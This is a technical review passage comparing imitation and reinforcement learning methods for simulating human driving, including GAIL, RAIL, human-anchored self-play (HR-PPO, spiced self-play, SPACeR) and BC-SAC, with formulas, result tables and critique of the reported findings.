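Many sets of weights $\theta_i$ can make the same drive optimal. The *maximum-entropy* version resolves the ambiguity by treating the human as someone who usually, but not always, picks a drive with a high reward. If $f_i^{\pi}$ is the total of feature $i$ over a drive $\pi$, its probability is

$$p(\pi\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\sum_i\theta_i f_i^{\pi}\right)$$

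where $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the candidate drives add up to 1. Training chooses the weights that make the recorded drives as probable as possible. The gradient for each weight is simple:

$$\sum_{\pi}p(\pi\mid\theta)\,f_i^{\pi}-\hat f_i$$

The first term is the feature's average value in the planner's drives, and $\hat f_i$ is its average value in the human's drives. If the planner strays further from the lane centre than the human does, the weight on that feature rises and straying is penalised more heavily. The weights stop changing when the averages match.

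Rosbach and colleagues used recordings from a prototype vehicle in a city, with object recognition switched off so that the planner dealt only with static surroundings. They report that the learned weights did better than weights that experts tuned by hand. Learning the weights addresses the trial-and-error tuning that Knox and colleagues found in eight research teams. But engineers still choose the features, and the weights cannot express a driving habit that the features do not capture.

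Another difficulty is the amount of computation required. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) explain in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that traditional methods of this kind generally run reinforcement learning repeatedly, because testing each new guess at the reward requires training a new policy.

### A discriminator as the reward

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) avoids both the hand-picked features and the repeated training runs. It trains a second network, the *discriminator*, alongside the policy. The discriminator receives a situation $s$ and an action $a$ and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from a human recording and not from the policy. The policy's reward is

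$$\tilde r(s,a)=-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)$$

An action that the discriminator rates as 10 per cent likely to be human receives a reward of 0.11, and one rated at 90 per cent receives 2.3. The two networks train in alternation. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences, which the policy must then correct.

If $\rho_h(s,a)$ and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ are how often a pair occurs in human driving and in the policy's, the best possible discriminator is $D=\rho_h/(\rho_h+\rho_\pi)$. The reward then becomes

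$$\tilde r=\log\left(1+\frac{\rho_h}{\rho_\pi}\right)$$

so the policy earns most for doing what people do more often than it does. When the two frequencies match everywhere, the discriminator can only guess, and every step earns $\log 2$, about 0.69.

In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Kuefler, Morton and colleagues applied GAIL to recordings of two Californian highways from the public NGSIM dataset. The dataset contains 45 minutes of traffic on each road, from free-flowing to fully congested. They put the policy in control of one car for ten seconds while the other cars replayed their recorded movements, except that a car about to hit the policy's car from behind could brake. They evaluated the policy by simulating 1,000 scenes 20 times each.

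Cloned policies stayed closest to the recordings for about the first two seconds, but then their errors built up. The GAIL policies stayed accurate for longer. Apart from a hand-written controller, only they remained on the road for extended stretches, and their lane-change rate was the closest to the human rate of any model. This stability may come partly from how the training was set up. The GAIL reward is always positive, and an episode ended if the car crashed, left the road or reversed, so a policy earned reward for staying in the simulation whether or not it drove like a human.

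GAIL's policy also kept alternating between slight left and slight right turns on straight roads, where people would hold the wheel still. Its average actions were close to human ones, but a passenger would notice the oscillation. Kuefler and colleagues suggest adding a hand-written penalty for it.

The best GAIL policy collided about as often as the hand-written controller, which combines IDM with a lane-changing rule and should not collide at all. The researchers blame the replayed traffic, so both rates are probably too high.

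### Adding penalties for bad driving

A policy trained to drive one car among replayed cars did badly when it later had to control many cars at once, because small errors by one car disrupted the cars around it. An extension called PS-GAIL trains one shared policy to control up to 100 cars together, but the cars still collided, braked hard and left the road too often. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) therefore combined the discriminator's reward with explicit penalties, in a method called reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL).

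The simpler version gives a fixed penalty $R$ for a collision or for going more than 10 cm over the road edge, and $R/2$ for braking harder than 3 m/s². If a car does several of these at once, only the largest penalty counts. The researchers searched values of $R$ from 0 to 5,000 and chose 2,000.

A smoother version starts penalizing the policy before it reaches the limit. The penalty for leaving the road grows steadily over the last half metre before the edge, and the braking penalty grows between 2 and 3 m/s². With this version, $R=1{,}000$ worked best.

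Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on 15 minutes of highway traffic and tested on the following 30, with the policy driving 100 cars for 20 seconds at a time. As expected, cars driven by both versions of RAIL collided, left the road and braked hard less often than those driven by PS-GAIL, since the penalties target these events. Driving also became more human in ways that no penalty covered. Lane changes per car, the time gap to the car in front and the distribution of speeds all moved closer to the recordings. The cars stayed closer to their recorded positions throughout the 20 seconds, and the smoother penalties gave the smaller errors.

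A safety penalty and a human reference can therefore support each other. Crashes and excursions off the road are rare in human driving, so a policy that avoids them spends more time in situations where the human data are informative. But if a penalty is strong enough to rule out an action, the policy cannot reproduce that action even where people use it. For example, people sometimes brake harder than 3 m/s², and a convincing simulated driver should too.

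### Fixed distances and learned scores

The main practical advantage of a distance reward is that it stays the same throughout training. A discriminator's reward changes whenever the discriminator does, so an action that earned a high reward early in training may earn little later. Canevaro and colleagues needed two extra techniques to keep AIRL from breaking down on nuPlan, and it still scored 28 points below the distance reward in reactive traffic. They may have tuned the distance reward more carefully because it was their preferred method. But PS-GAIL also used several stabilising measures, including a memory of past drives and a rescaling of the rewards.

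The gap nearly closes on easier problems. In a simple highway simulator, where the demonstrations came from IDM drivers and not from people, 9.3 per cent of AIRL's episodes ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 7.3 per cent for the distance reward. This is not a clear difference, given the variation between runs. However, AIRL needed three times as many training steps to reach this result, and each step took longer.

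Learned scores take more computation because they require training a second network. According to the 2020 review by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, PS-GAIL trains its discriminator for 40 passes in every round of policy training. Calculating a distance takes almost no computation, although training in simulation is still slower than cloning. DriveMLP needed about 112 hours of computing on a modest graphics processor, nearly five times as much as the cloned version of the same network.

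Distance-based rewards compare less well when several drives would be equally good. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, along lines $2d$ apart, and nothing in the scene predicts which. A penalty on squared distance from the recorded drive averages $2d^2$ for a policy that picks a side and only $d^2$ for one that aims for the middle, so it favours driving at the obstacle. A plain distance penalty averages $d$ for both policies, so it doesn't favour picking a side either.

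DriveMLP's exponential favours picking a side over staying in the middle. With $x=d/(3\kappa)$, the position factor averages $(1+e^{-2x})/2$ for a policy that always takes the same side and $e^{-x}$ for one that stays in the middle, so the first is better by a factor of $\cosh x$. Canevaro and colleagues give the larger factor $e^{x}$, which counts only the recordings in which the human took the same side as the policy. At $x=1$ the two factors are 1.5 and 2.7. Even with the exponential, a policy that always passes on the left loses reward in half the scenes for a choice that no passenger would object to.

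A discriminator compares the policy with the whole set of human drives rather than one recording, so passing on either side can earn a high reward. If people pass on each side equally often, a policy that always passes on the left takes those actions twice as often as people do, and each earns $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. A policy that splits its choices as people do earns 0.69. The reward therefore encourages the policy to match how often people make each choice, as well as the actions they take.

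The discriminator also works when traffic departs from the recording. It evaluates only whether the current situation and action look human, so all the cars in a simulation can react to one another during training, as they do in PS-GAIL. A distance reward cannot be used this way because, once the other cars react, the recorded drive may no longer suit the traffic around the car.

In practice, GAIL preserves variety less well than its formula implies. The review by Bhattacharyya and colleagues describes a test on an oval track with four kinds of simulated driver: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating. GAIL kept to a driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average of all four. A modified version, Burn-InfoGAIL, first estimates the style from a stretch of the driver's recorded driving and passes this estimate to the policy when it takes over. Burn-InfoGAIL stayed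 closest to the original driver's speed and position for the longest time. The four styles came from fixed settings of a car-following formula, and real drivers are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups.

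## Penalties for departing from a learned model of human driving

A frozen model of human driving can score actions in reactive traffic, where a reward based on distance from reference driving is no longer meaningful. Its scores also stay fixed throughout training, unlike a discriminator's.

Designers first train a model by behavioural cloning on recorded drives. They then freeze this model, called the *anchor*, and train a second network by self-play. The second network receives a task reward and a KL penalty when its action probabilities differ from the anchor's.

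### The precedent in board games

The method comes from research on games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that this guarantee disappears when players also need to cooperate. There may be arbitrarily many conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few of them.

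*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the human convention even if it learned a different one with copies of itself. For games like Diplomacy, the paper's method subtracts a KL penalty from each player's expected reward. The penalty is based on KL(player's policy ‖ anchor), where the anchor is a policy cloned from human play.

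A related experiment in chess suggests that a program can become stronger without becoming less like a human player. A cloned model correctly predicted 53.2 per cent of the moves of players rated about 1900. When Jacob and colleagues let the program search ahead while staying close to that model, the figure rose to 54.3 per cent. With some settings, the program both predicted moves better than the model alone and won more than 90 per cent of games against it. This is probably because strong players plan ahead, which a model that only predicts the next move does not do.

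Diplomacy is closer to traffic because seven players move simultaneously and often need one another's support to gain territory. In the version without messages, they can signal their intentions only through their moves. An earlier self-play program, DORA, did very well among copies of itself but badly among human-like players. Starting its training from a cloned human policy helped, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that its play still drifted from human conventions. They therefore kept the penalty for departing from the human policy throughout self-play.

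The program Diplodocus draws the penalty weight at random for each simulated player, so some players imitate people closely and others mostly maximize reward. When choosing its own move, it uses a low weight but models the other players as behaving more like people. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, one program played anonymously with six people in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

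None of the driving systems discussed below has been tested in a comparable way with people who respond to it. These systems also use a simpler form of the method, in which all the learning cars share one policy and one penalty weight. The cars therefore train mainly with others that follow the same policy, whereas Diplodocus could prepare for partners that acted more like humans than it did.

### How the anchor acts during training

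For driving, the loss that training reduces is typically

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\;\mathbb E_{o\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi$ is the policy, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $o$ is what a car observes. The notation $o\sim\pi$ means that the average covers the situations the policy itself reaches. After each batch of simulated driving, the system runs the anchor on the cars' observations and compares its probabilities with the policy's. Both networks must therefore choose from the same set of actions.

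Since the anchor is fixed, reducing the reference-first penalty amounts to training the policy to predict actions drawn from the anchor. This resembles Ross and colleagues' DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches, except that a cloned model replaces the human expert. The model's labels are easy to obtain but unreliable, because the anchor must give probabilities even in situations that no recorded driver faced. The task reward has to correct the resulting mistakes.

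The recordings of human driving contain positions but no steering or pedal commands, so designers infer the action that would move the simulated car from each recorded position to the next. Rounding each action to the nearest available one introduces errors, which can be large if the set of actions is coarse.

### HR-PPO, the first test in traffic

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the method to driving and called it *human-regularised PPO* (HR-PPO). They trained in 200 scenes in Nocturne, a two-dimensional simulator built on Waymo recordings. They trained the anchor on the recording vehicle's drive in each scene, about 30 minutes of driving in total.

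A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. Crashing has no explicit penalty, but it removes the car from the scene, so the car can no longer earn the goal reward. The loss weights PPO at 0.94 and the KL penalty at 0.06, the best of nine values tried. Training took 140 million steps and about five days on one graphics processor.

The table gives results as percentages over 10,000 unseen scenes. In the replay tests, the policy controls one randomly chosen vehicle, and a collision counts no matter who caused it. PPO is the same self-play system without the anchor.

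| Policy | Goal, among copies | Collision, among copies | Goal, replay | Off-road, replay | Collision, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned anchor | 49.2 | 14.1 | 44.0 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| PPO | 85.7 | 8.9 | 67.4 | 7.0 | 27.3 |
| HR-PPO | 86.7 | 6.4 | 76.3 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| HR-PPO, trained in replay | 76.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 |

The penalty makes little difference when copies of the policy drive every vehicle, but it nearly halves collisions with replayed human traffic. The car also leaves the road more often with the penalty. The 93 per cent success rate in Cornelisse and Vinitsky's abstract was measured on the 200 training scenes, with copies of the policy driving every vehicle.

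The claim that self-play outperforms training directly against replayed traffic is only partly supported. When tested in replay, HR-PPO reached its goal more often after self-play than after training against replayed traffic, but it also collided more often, in 14.7 per cent of drives compared with 11.4 per cent.

To measure coordination, Cornelisse and Vinitsky ran the same training scenes twice, first with copies of the policy driving the other vehicles and then with those vehicles replaying recorded traffic. PPO's collision rate rose from 4 to 24 per cent, and HR-PPO's from 3 to 10 per cent. They also counted how many other vehicles' recorded paths crossed the controlled vehicle's path within five seconds. For vehicles with at least one crossing, PPO collided 40 to 65 per cent of the time in replay, while HR-PPO's collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher in replay than with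 copies. This difference is much smaller in the overall averages because 73 per cent of the vehicles had no crossings.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched videos of 50 scenes, in which HR-PPO seemed to anticipate human driving better than PPO and keep more distance. Timing may also explain part of the result. When the policy controlled every vehicle, PPO's speed differed from the human driver's by 5.1 m/s on average, and HR-PPO's by 1.8 m/s. Replayed traffic leaves a gap where the original car drove, so a policy that roughly matches the human's timing stays in that gap without negotiating. A replay test cannot separate this advantage from skill at interacting with people.

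HR-PPO also had a lower displacement score, 0.54 against PPO's 1.32. The printed formula takes the square root before dividing by the number of steps, so these scores are not average distances in metres. A car that stayed 5 m from the human for 80 steps would score only 0.56.

HR-PPO corrected many of the faults in its human data. Replaying the human's actions with the coarse set of actions took a randomly chosen vehicle off the road in 12 per cent of scenes. When HR-PPO drove all the vehicles in its training scenes, it left the road in 3.5 per cent of cases. However, its off-road rate rose with the penalty weight, which suggests that it still copied some bad actions from the data.

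HR-PPO did worse than PPO when training was repeated with ten random seeds, which change the random choices made during training. The repetition used only 50 scenes, to save computing time. HR-PPO reached its goal 91.1 per cent of the time and collided 5.0 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 and 3.3 per cent for PPO, and its results varied more between runs. These figures resemble the earlier results among copies of the same policy, so they do not contradict the benefit in replayed traffic. They do suggest that the penalty reduces performance somewhat when there is no human convention to match.

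### Thirty minutes of driving and 63 years of simulation

Nocturne runs at about 2,000 steps per second, which was too slow for much testing of how much human data an anchor needs. PufferDrive, the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used two years later, reaches 390,000 steps per second. Their method, *spiced self-play*, trains a policy for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The method keeps the sparse reward for arriving without a crash and uses a penalty weight of 0.075.

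The four anchors learned from 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 nine-second scenes, or about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours. Their training data included only the path of Waymo's own car in each scene, driven by an expert, because that car's recorded positions are the most accurate. The policy started from random behaviour each time, and during training it controlled every car, pedestrian and cyclist.

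The table shows results for the recording car in 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed traffic. A clean drive reaches the goal without a collision or road-edge crossing. SMART here has extra closed-loop training with the CAT-K method.

| Human data | At-fault collisions (%) | All collisions (%) | Off-road (%) | Clean drives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
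| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| 52 days (SMART) | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fall by two-thirds. Total collisions fall by only a quarter, because collisions that are not the car's fault under the rule rise from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. The 10-minute anchor raises them to 2.5 per cent, which makes total collisions more common than with no anchor. Hesitant driving among replayed cars may explain these extra collisions. Some of them would not happen in real traffic, but the at-fault rate alone makes the anchor look more effective than it is.

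Off-road events more than double with the 30-minute anchor, from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. This increase offsets the drop in collisions, so the share of clean drives hardly changes. The cloned anchor drives poorly, and a reference-first penalty tends to preserve some of its mistakes. The human data may also contribute. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own actions in the simulator, the car crossed a road edge in 0.8 per cent of scenes, or 1.2 per cent when the actions were rounded.

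The comparison with SMART is uneven because the systems differ in their inputs, as well as 2,500-fold in the amount of human data. SMART predicts motion from the map and past movements, while the self-play policies also receive their goal position. This probably explains much of SMART's low share of clean drives. The at-fault rate is a fairer comparison, and the 30-minute policy's rate is less than half of SMART's.

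### Pace, resemblance and the severity of crashes

The anchor's clearest effect is to slow the policy down, lengthening the average drive from 38 steps to 64. This is a drawback if the aim is to arrive quickly, but not if the aim is to drive like a person. The goal is the recorded driver's position at the end of the scene, which can be up to 90 steps long, so the anchored policy probably still arrives before the recorded driver did in many scenes.

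The displacement figures support this. With the 30-minute anchor, the average distance from the human driver falls from 14.1 to 5.9 m. Most of the improvement is along the path, where the error falls from 13.3 to 5.6 m, while the sideways error falls from 2.4 to 1.3 m. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the unanchored policy's sideways error mainly to swerving around replayed cars.

The WOSAC realism score rises from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and does not improve with more. SMART scores 0.755.

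Collisions are also less severe with an anchor. The mean change in the car's speed at impact falls from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s, and the largest change falls from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. Severe collisions, in which the speed changes by more than 15 miles per hour, fall from 23.3 per cent of 213 at-fault collisions to 2.0 per cent of 62. That is a drop from about 50 severe collisions in 10,000 drives to about one.

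This is a larger safety gain than the collision rate alone indicates, and slower driving may account for much of it. Cornelisse and colleagues do not specify which anchor they used here, though the number of collisions is closest to that of the three-hour anchor.

### Harder scenes and reactive traffic

The anchor's advantage is smaller in the 200 scenes where the car's path crosses others most often. Cornelisse and colleagues ran each scene ten times, both with replayed traffic and with IDM cars. The figures are percentages of drives.

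| Human data | At-fault, replay | All collisions, replay | At-fault, IDM | All collisions, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 8.7 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 3 hours | 2.8 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| 30 hours | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 52 days (SMART) | 2.7 | 5.4 | – | – |

In these scenes, the 30-minute policy's at-fault rate in replay is 2.6 per cent and SMART's is 2.7 per cent, each plus or minus 0.4 points. The policy reduces the rate by about half compared with self-play without an anchor, whereas the reduction in ordinary scenes was two-thirds. These figures do not support Cornelisse and colleagues' claim that their policies keep the same margins over the alternatives.

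The IDM columns better test whether the policy learns more from the anchor than how to stay in the gap that a recording leaves. With 30 minutes of data, the at-fault rate falls from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, and with 3 hours it hardly falls. Only the 30-hour anchor gives a clear improvement. The benefit in reactive traffic therefore appears real but smaller, and it seems to need more human data. Because IDM cars are not people, a policy that had learned human conventions might gain more among real drivers than this test can detect.

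The published settings for spiced self-play list a single seed, and no repeated runs are reported, so the evidence for comparing anchors is weak. In the ten-seed test of HR-PPO, the standard deviation of the collision rate between runs was about a third of its average. If spiced self-play varies as much, the fall from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent in ordinary scenes would probably hold up in repeated runs, but the ranking of the three larger anchors might change.

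Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies to drive a single car directly among replayed vehicles. These policies had an at-fault rate of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in replay, lower than that of any anchored self-play policy. When copies of them drove all the vehicles, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. Self-play therefore prepares a policy less well for the replay test, but gives it practice with traffic that reacts.

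They suggest letting the anchor drive some of the other cars during training, so that the policy would meet partners more human than itself, as Diplodocus did. They also suggest including more difficult scenes.

### SPACeR and a reference that sees the whole scene

The anchors described so far receive only one car's view at one moment. SPACeR, by Chang and colleagues, instead uses a SMART model trained with CAT-K as its reference. This model has 3.2 million parameters and learned from about 500,000 Waymo scenes. It receives the entire map and every vehicle's past movements, and outputs separate action probabilities for each vehicle. The policy it guides has only about 65,000 parameters and receives a local view within 50 m, with no history.

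The reference can respond to things that the policy cannot observe, such as a vehicle braking 80 m ahead. The policy can then only learn what people do on average in situations that look the same to it. Chang and colleagues compare the reference to a teacher with privileged information.

Both networks choose from 200 short movements, made by grouping similar pieces of recorded driving. SMART normally generates traffic one step at a time, which is slow. Here it only scores movements the policy has already made, so one pass through the network covers a whole batch. Memory limits still halved the number of simulated worlds, and training ran about half as fast as it did without a reference. Each run lasted 1 billion steps and took one to two days.

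Training uses the reference in both a log-likelihood reward and a policy-first KL penalty. Removing parts of this design shows that the KL penalty accounts for nearly all of its effect.

| Training signal | Realism score | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 |
| Goal reward and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.1 |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| KL penalty, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road | 0.74 | 4.7 |
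| The same with the likelihood reward | 0.74 | 4.7 |

Without the KL penalty, the likelihood reward makes the policy favour the most common actions and lose variety, as the formulas for the best policy predict. This explains the lower realism score but not the 21 m displacement. The displacement may occur because reaching the goal quickly ends the negative rewards sooner, if the system removes cars on arrival. Chang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

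Removing the goal reward raised realism slightly. A discounted reward for arrival encourages speeding, and the KL penalty already encourages the car to move along the road. The KL penalty can therefore replace part of the task reward, though the collision and off-road penalties remain.

The main comparison covers only vehicles, with pedestrians and cyclists repeating their recorded movements:

| Method | Realism score | minADE (m) | Scenes simulated per second |
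|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.710 | 12.7 | 212 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 | 22.5 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 | 22.5 |

SPACeR produces much more realistic driving than self-play without a reference and runs about nine times as fast as the imitation models. Chang and colleagues also report that it has fewer collisions and off-road events than either imitation model. CAT-K's motion is still the most humanlike, so SPACeR's small policy does not fully reproduce its reference.

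In this comparison, HR-PPO's anchor had learned from the full Waymo training set and predicted recorded actions with 92 per cent accuracy, so HR-PPO's poor result does not show that small amounts of human data are insufficient. The penalty weight may matter more. Chang and colleagues gave HR-PPO a weight of 0.01 because larger values made training unstable, whereas SPACeR could be trained with weights up to 1. The gap of 0.025 between the two methods could come from the stronger penalty, the wider view of the scene or the better model, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

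The quality of the reference model seems the least likely of the three. In a further test, the SPACeR policy still reached a realism score of 0.732 with a reference model that had only 0.3 million parameters and scored 0.636 itself.

### Replayed pedestrians and incompatible scores

Cornelisse and colleagues object that SPACeR trained its policy among pedestrians and cyclists who replayed recorded human movements. The policy could have learned from those movements as well as from the reference, so it is hard to tell how much the reference contributed. Cornelisse and colleagues avoid this problem by having their own system control all road users during training.

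The objection is correct about the main experiment, but the replayed pedestrians alone cannot explain SPACeR's score of 0.741, because the PPO baseline trained among the same pedestrians and scored 0.710. Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the policy controlled every type of road user during training. On pedestrians and cyclists alone, SPACeR scored 0.729, compared with 0.648 for PPO and 0.668 for HR-PPO. Without the KL penalty, SPACeR's score fell to 0.607. These results answer the objection for pedestrians and cyclists, but there is no matching result for cars.

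It is also unclear whether the penalty in spiced self-play suits pedestrians. The anchor learned only from a car's movements, but the loss as written applies the penalty to every road user the policy controls. A model of one car is probably a poor guide to how people walk, and Cornelisse and colleagues do not report pedestrian realism separately.

The realism scores of the two systems cannot be compared directly. SPACeR scores 0.741 and spiced self-play 0.725, but self-play without any reference also scores higher in the SPACeR tests, at 0.710 against 0.680. That difference of 0.030 is almost as large as SPACeR's entire gain. The tests use different simulators, action sets and scenes, and SPACeR's scores exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The displacement figures are not comparable either, because one is an average and the other is the best of 32 attempts.

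In its own tests, Spiced self-play closes 60 per cent of the gap between unanchored self-play and the CAT-K model, and SPACeR closes 55 per cent in its tests. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different versions of CAT-K and trained their baselines for very different lengths of time. It gives no reason to think that the large reference produces more humanlike driving than the small one.

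### How much human driving an anchor needs

In the tests of spiced self-play, 10 minutes of data is too little, and 30 minutes gives most of the benefit in ordinary scenes. More data still helps where traffic interacts closely. In the 200 hardest scenes, the total collision rate in replay falls steadily from 6.9 per cent with 10 minutes of data to 4.2 per cent with 30 hours.

The 30-minute figure depends on other recorded information, because the simulator takes its road maps, starting positions and goals from real scenes. The number of scenes has a much greater effect than the amount of driving data. With the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent after training in ten scenes and 0.7 per cent after training in 50,000. The scene information costs less to collect than clean driving data, but it still comes from observing human traffic. A goal recorded from a real drive also gives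 the policy part of the human's route.

The 30 minutes are also unusually varied, since they come from 200 separate nine-second scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues say their method reduces reward design to an hour of data collection, but an hour of continuous driving by one person in one town would probably contain fewer kinds of junction and less varied traffic. All the recordings come from Waymo's cars and expert drivers, and the experiments do not test whether 30 minutes would be enough where driving habits vary more.

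So little data can suffice partly because the anchor only has to make human choices more likely where several actions would be safe. It does not have to drive well, because self-play teaches the policy to avoid crashes. The 30-minute anchor finishes 37 per cent of scenes cleanly, and the policy trained with it finishes 97 per cent.

In Cornelisse and colleagues' results, the realism score stops rising after 30 minutes of data. They suggest that the quality of the anchor limits the score, which is doubtful because the 30-hour anchor drives much better than the 30-minute one without improving realism. SPACeR's insensitivity to the size of its reference is further evidence against this explanation. The penalty weight and the pressure to arrive early may limit the score more.

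## Reinforcement learning that corrects an imitation-trained policy

Designers can train a policy to do most of the driving by imitating human recordings, then use reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, instead of anchoring self-play to a model of human driving. Cloned policies need this correction because their errors compound in closed loop, and because people crash so rarely that recordings contain few examples of how to avoid a crash. Chang and colleagues contrast this pretrain-then-fine-tune approach with their own "RL-first" approach.

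### One objective for imitation and safety

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two kinds of training at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, joins behavioural cloning to soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which a second network estimates the return of each action. The policy maximises

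$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the return from the policy's own driving. The second is the log-probability that the policy assigns to the human's action, averaged over the recordings $\mathcal D$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. In practice, training alternates eight reinforcement learning updates with one imitation update.

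Up to a constant, the second term is a reference-first KL penalty with the recorded drivers as the reference. Unlike the penalty in spiced self-play, it covers only situations in the recorded data. It therefore doesn't need a cloned model to predict what a human would do in other situations, but in those situations only the reward guides the policy.

The reward covers only safety:

$$R=\min(d_{\text{car}}-1,\,0)+\text{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\,-2,\,0)$$

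Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The "clip" keeps the second term between −2 and 0. Passing 40 cm from a parked car reduces the reward by 0.6 points per step, and the edge penalty grows from zero at one metre inside the road to 2 points at one metre outside. The reward is never positive and includes nothing for progress, so a car that stands still in an empty lane gets the best possible return, and only the imitation term trains the policy to drive.

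### Fewer failures in hard scenes, less progress

Lu and colleagues divided the recordings into ten-second scenes and ranked them by difficulty, using a classifier that predicted whether an existing planner would crash or nearly crash in each scene. The classifier was trained on about 86,000 human-labelled examples. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes. MGAIL is a form of GAIL that also trains in closed loop but has no safety reward. A failure is any collision or departure from the road in log replay.

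| Method | Failures, hardest 1% (%) | Failures, hardest 10% (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Progress relative to human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97 |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88 |

In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC fails 38 per cent less often than MGAIL, 40 per cent less often than reinforcement learning alone and 55 per cent less often than cloning. But over all scenes, MGAIL fails slightly less often than BC-SAC. The difference in the table is within the variation between the three training runs, but it widens when both methods train on the full dataset, where MGAIL's failure rate is 2.48 per cent and BC-SAC's is 3.35 per cent. The safety reward therefore helps where human examples are scarce, but this experiment gives no evidence that it improves on good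 closed-loop imitation in ordinary traffic.

BC-SAC also drives less distance, so it has fewer chances to crash. If its progress in the hardest scenes matches its overall progress, counting failures per unit of distance reduces its advantage over MGAIL from 38 to about 32 per cent. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major rise in failures, but a large one made performance worse.

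The reward also partly makes up for missing data. When the training set shrank from the hardest 10 per cent of scenes to the hardest 1 per cent, cloning's failure rate on the hardest 10 per cent more than doubled, to 7.84 per cent, while BC-SAC's rose by about half, to 2.96 per cent.

The evidence on naturalness is limited. SAC without imitation swerved and accelerated abruptly, using the extremes of its steering and acceleration range far more often than people do, while BC-SAC's distribution of actions resembled the human one. However, BC-SAC's failures suggest that it lost some human habits. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from BC-SAC and 40 from MGAIL by type. Encroaching on another lane caused seven of BC-SAC's failures and none of MGAIL's, and the reward has no term for lanes. MGAIL had more sideswipes (16 against 8) and more departures from the road (8 against 2). In 15 of BC-SAC's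 failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed road user hit the car after the car had diverged from the recording, which is a known weakness of log replay.

A combination of this kind also came second to the distance reward when Canevaro and colleagues trained one network in four ways.

### Fine-tuning with recorded positions

BC-SAC learns from people and from the reward at the same time. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, another Waymo paper, separate the two stages. They first train a traffic model, based on an earlier design called MotionLM, to predict human movements. The model chooses an acceleration for every road user at each step, so its predictions can serve as the simulation for the second stage. In that stage, road user $i$ receives

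$$r_{t,i}=-\lVert p_{t,i}-q_{t,i}\rVert-\lambda\,C_{t,i}$$

where $p_{t,i}$ and $q_{t,i}$ are its simulated and recorded positions, and $C_{t,i}$ is 1 if it overlaps another road user and 0 otherwise. Training uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The loss has no KL or imitation term, so the recorded positions in the reward are the only human reference in the second stage.

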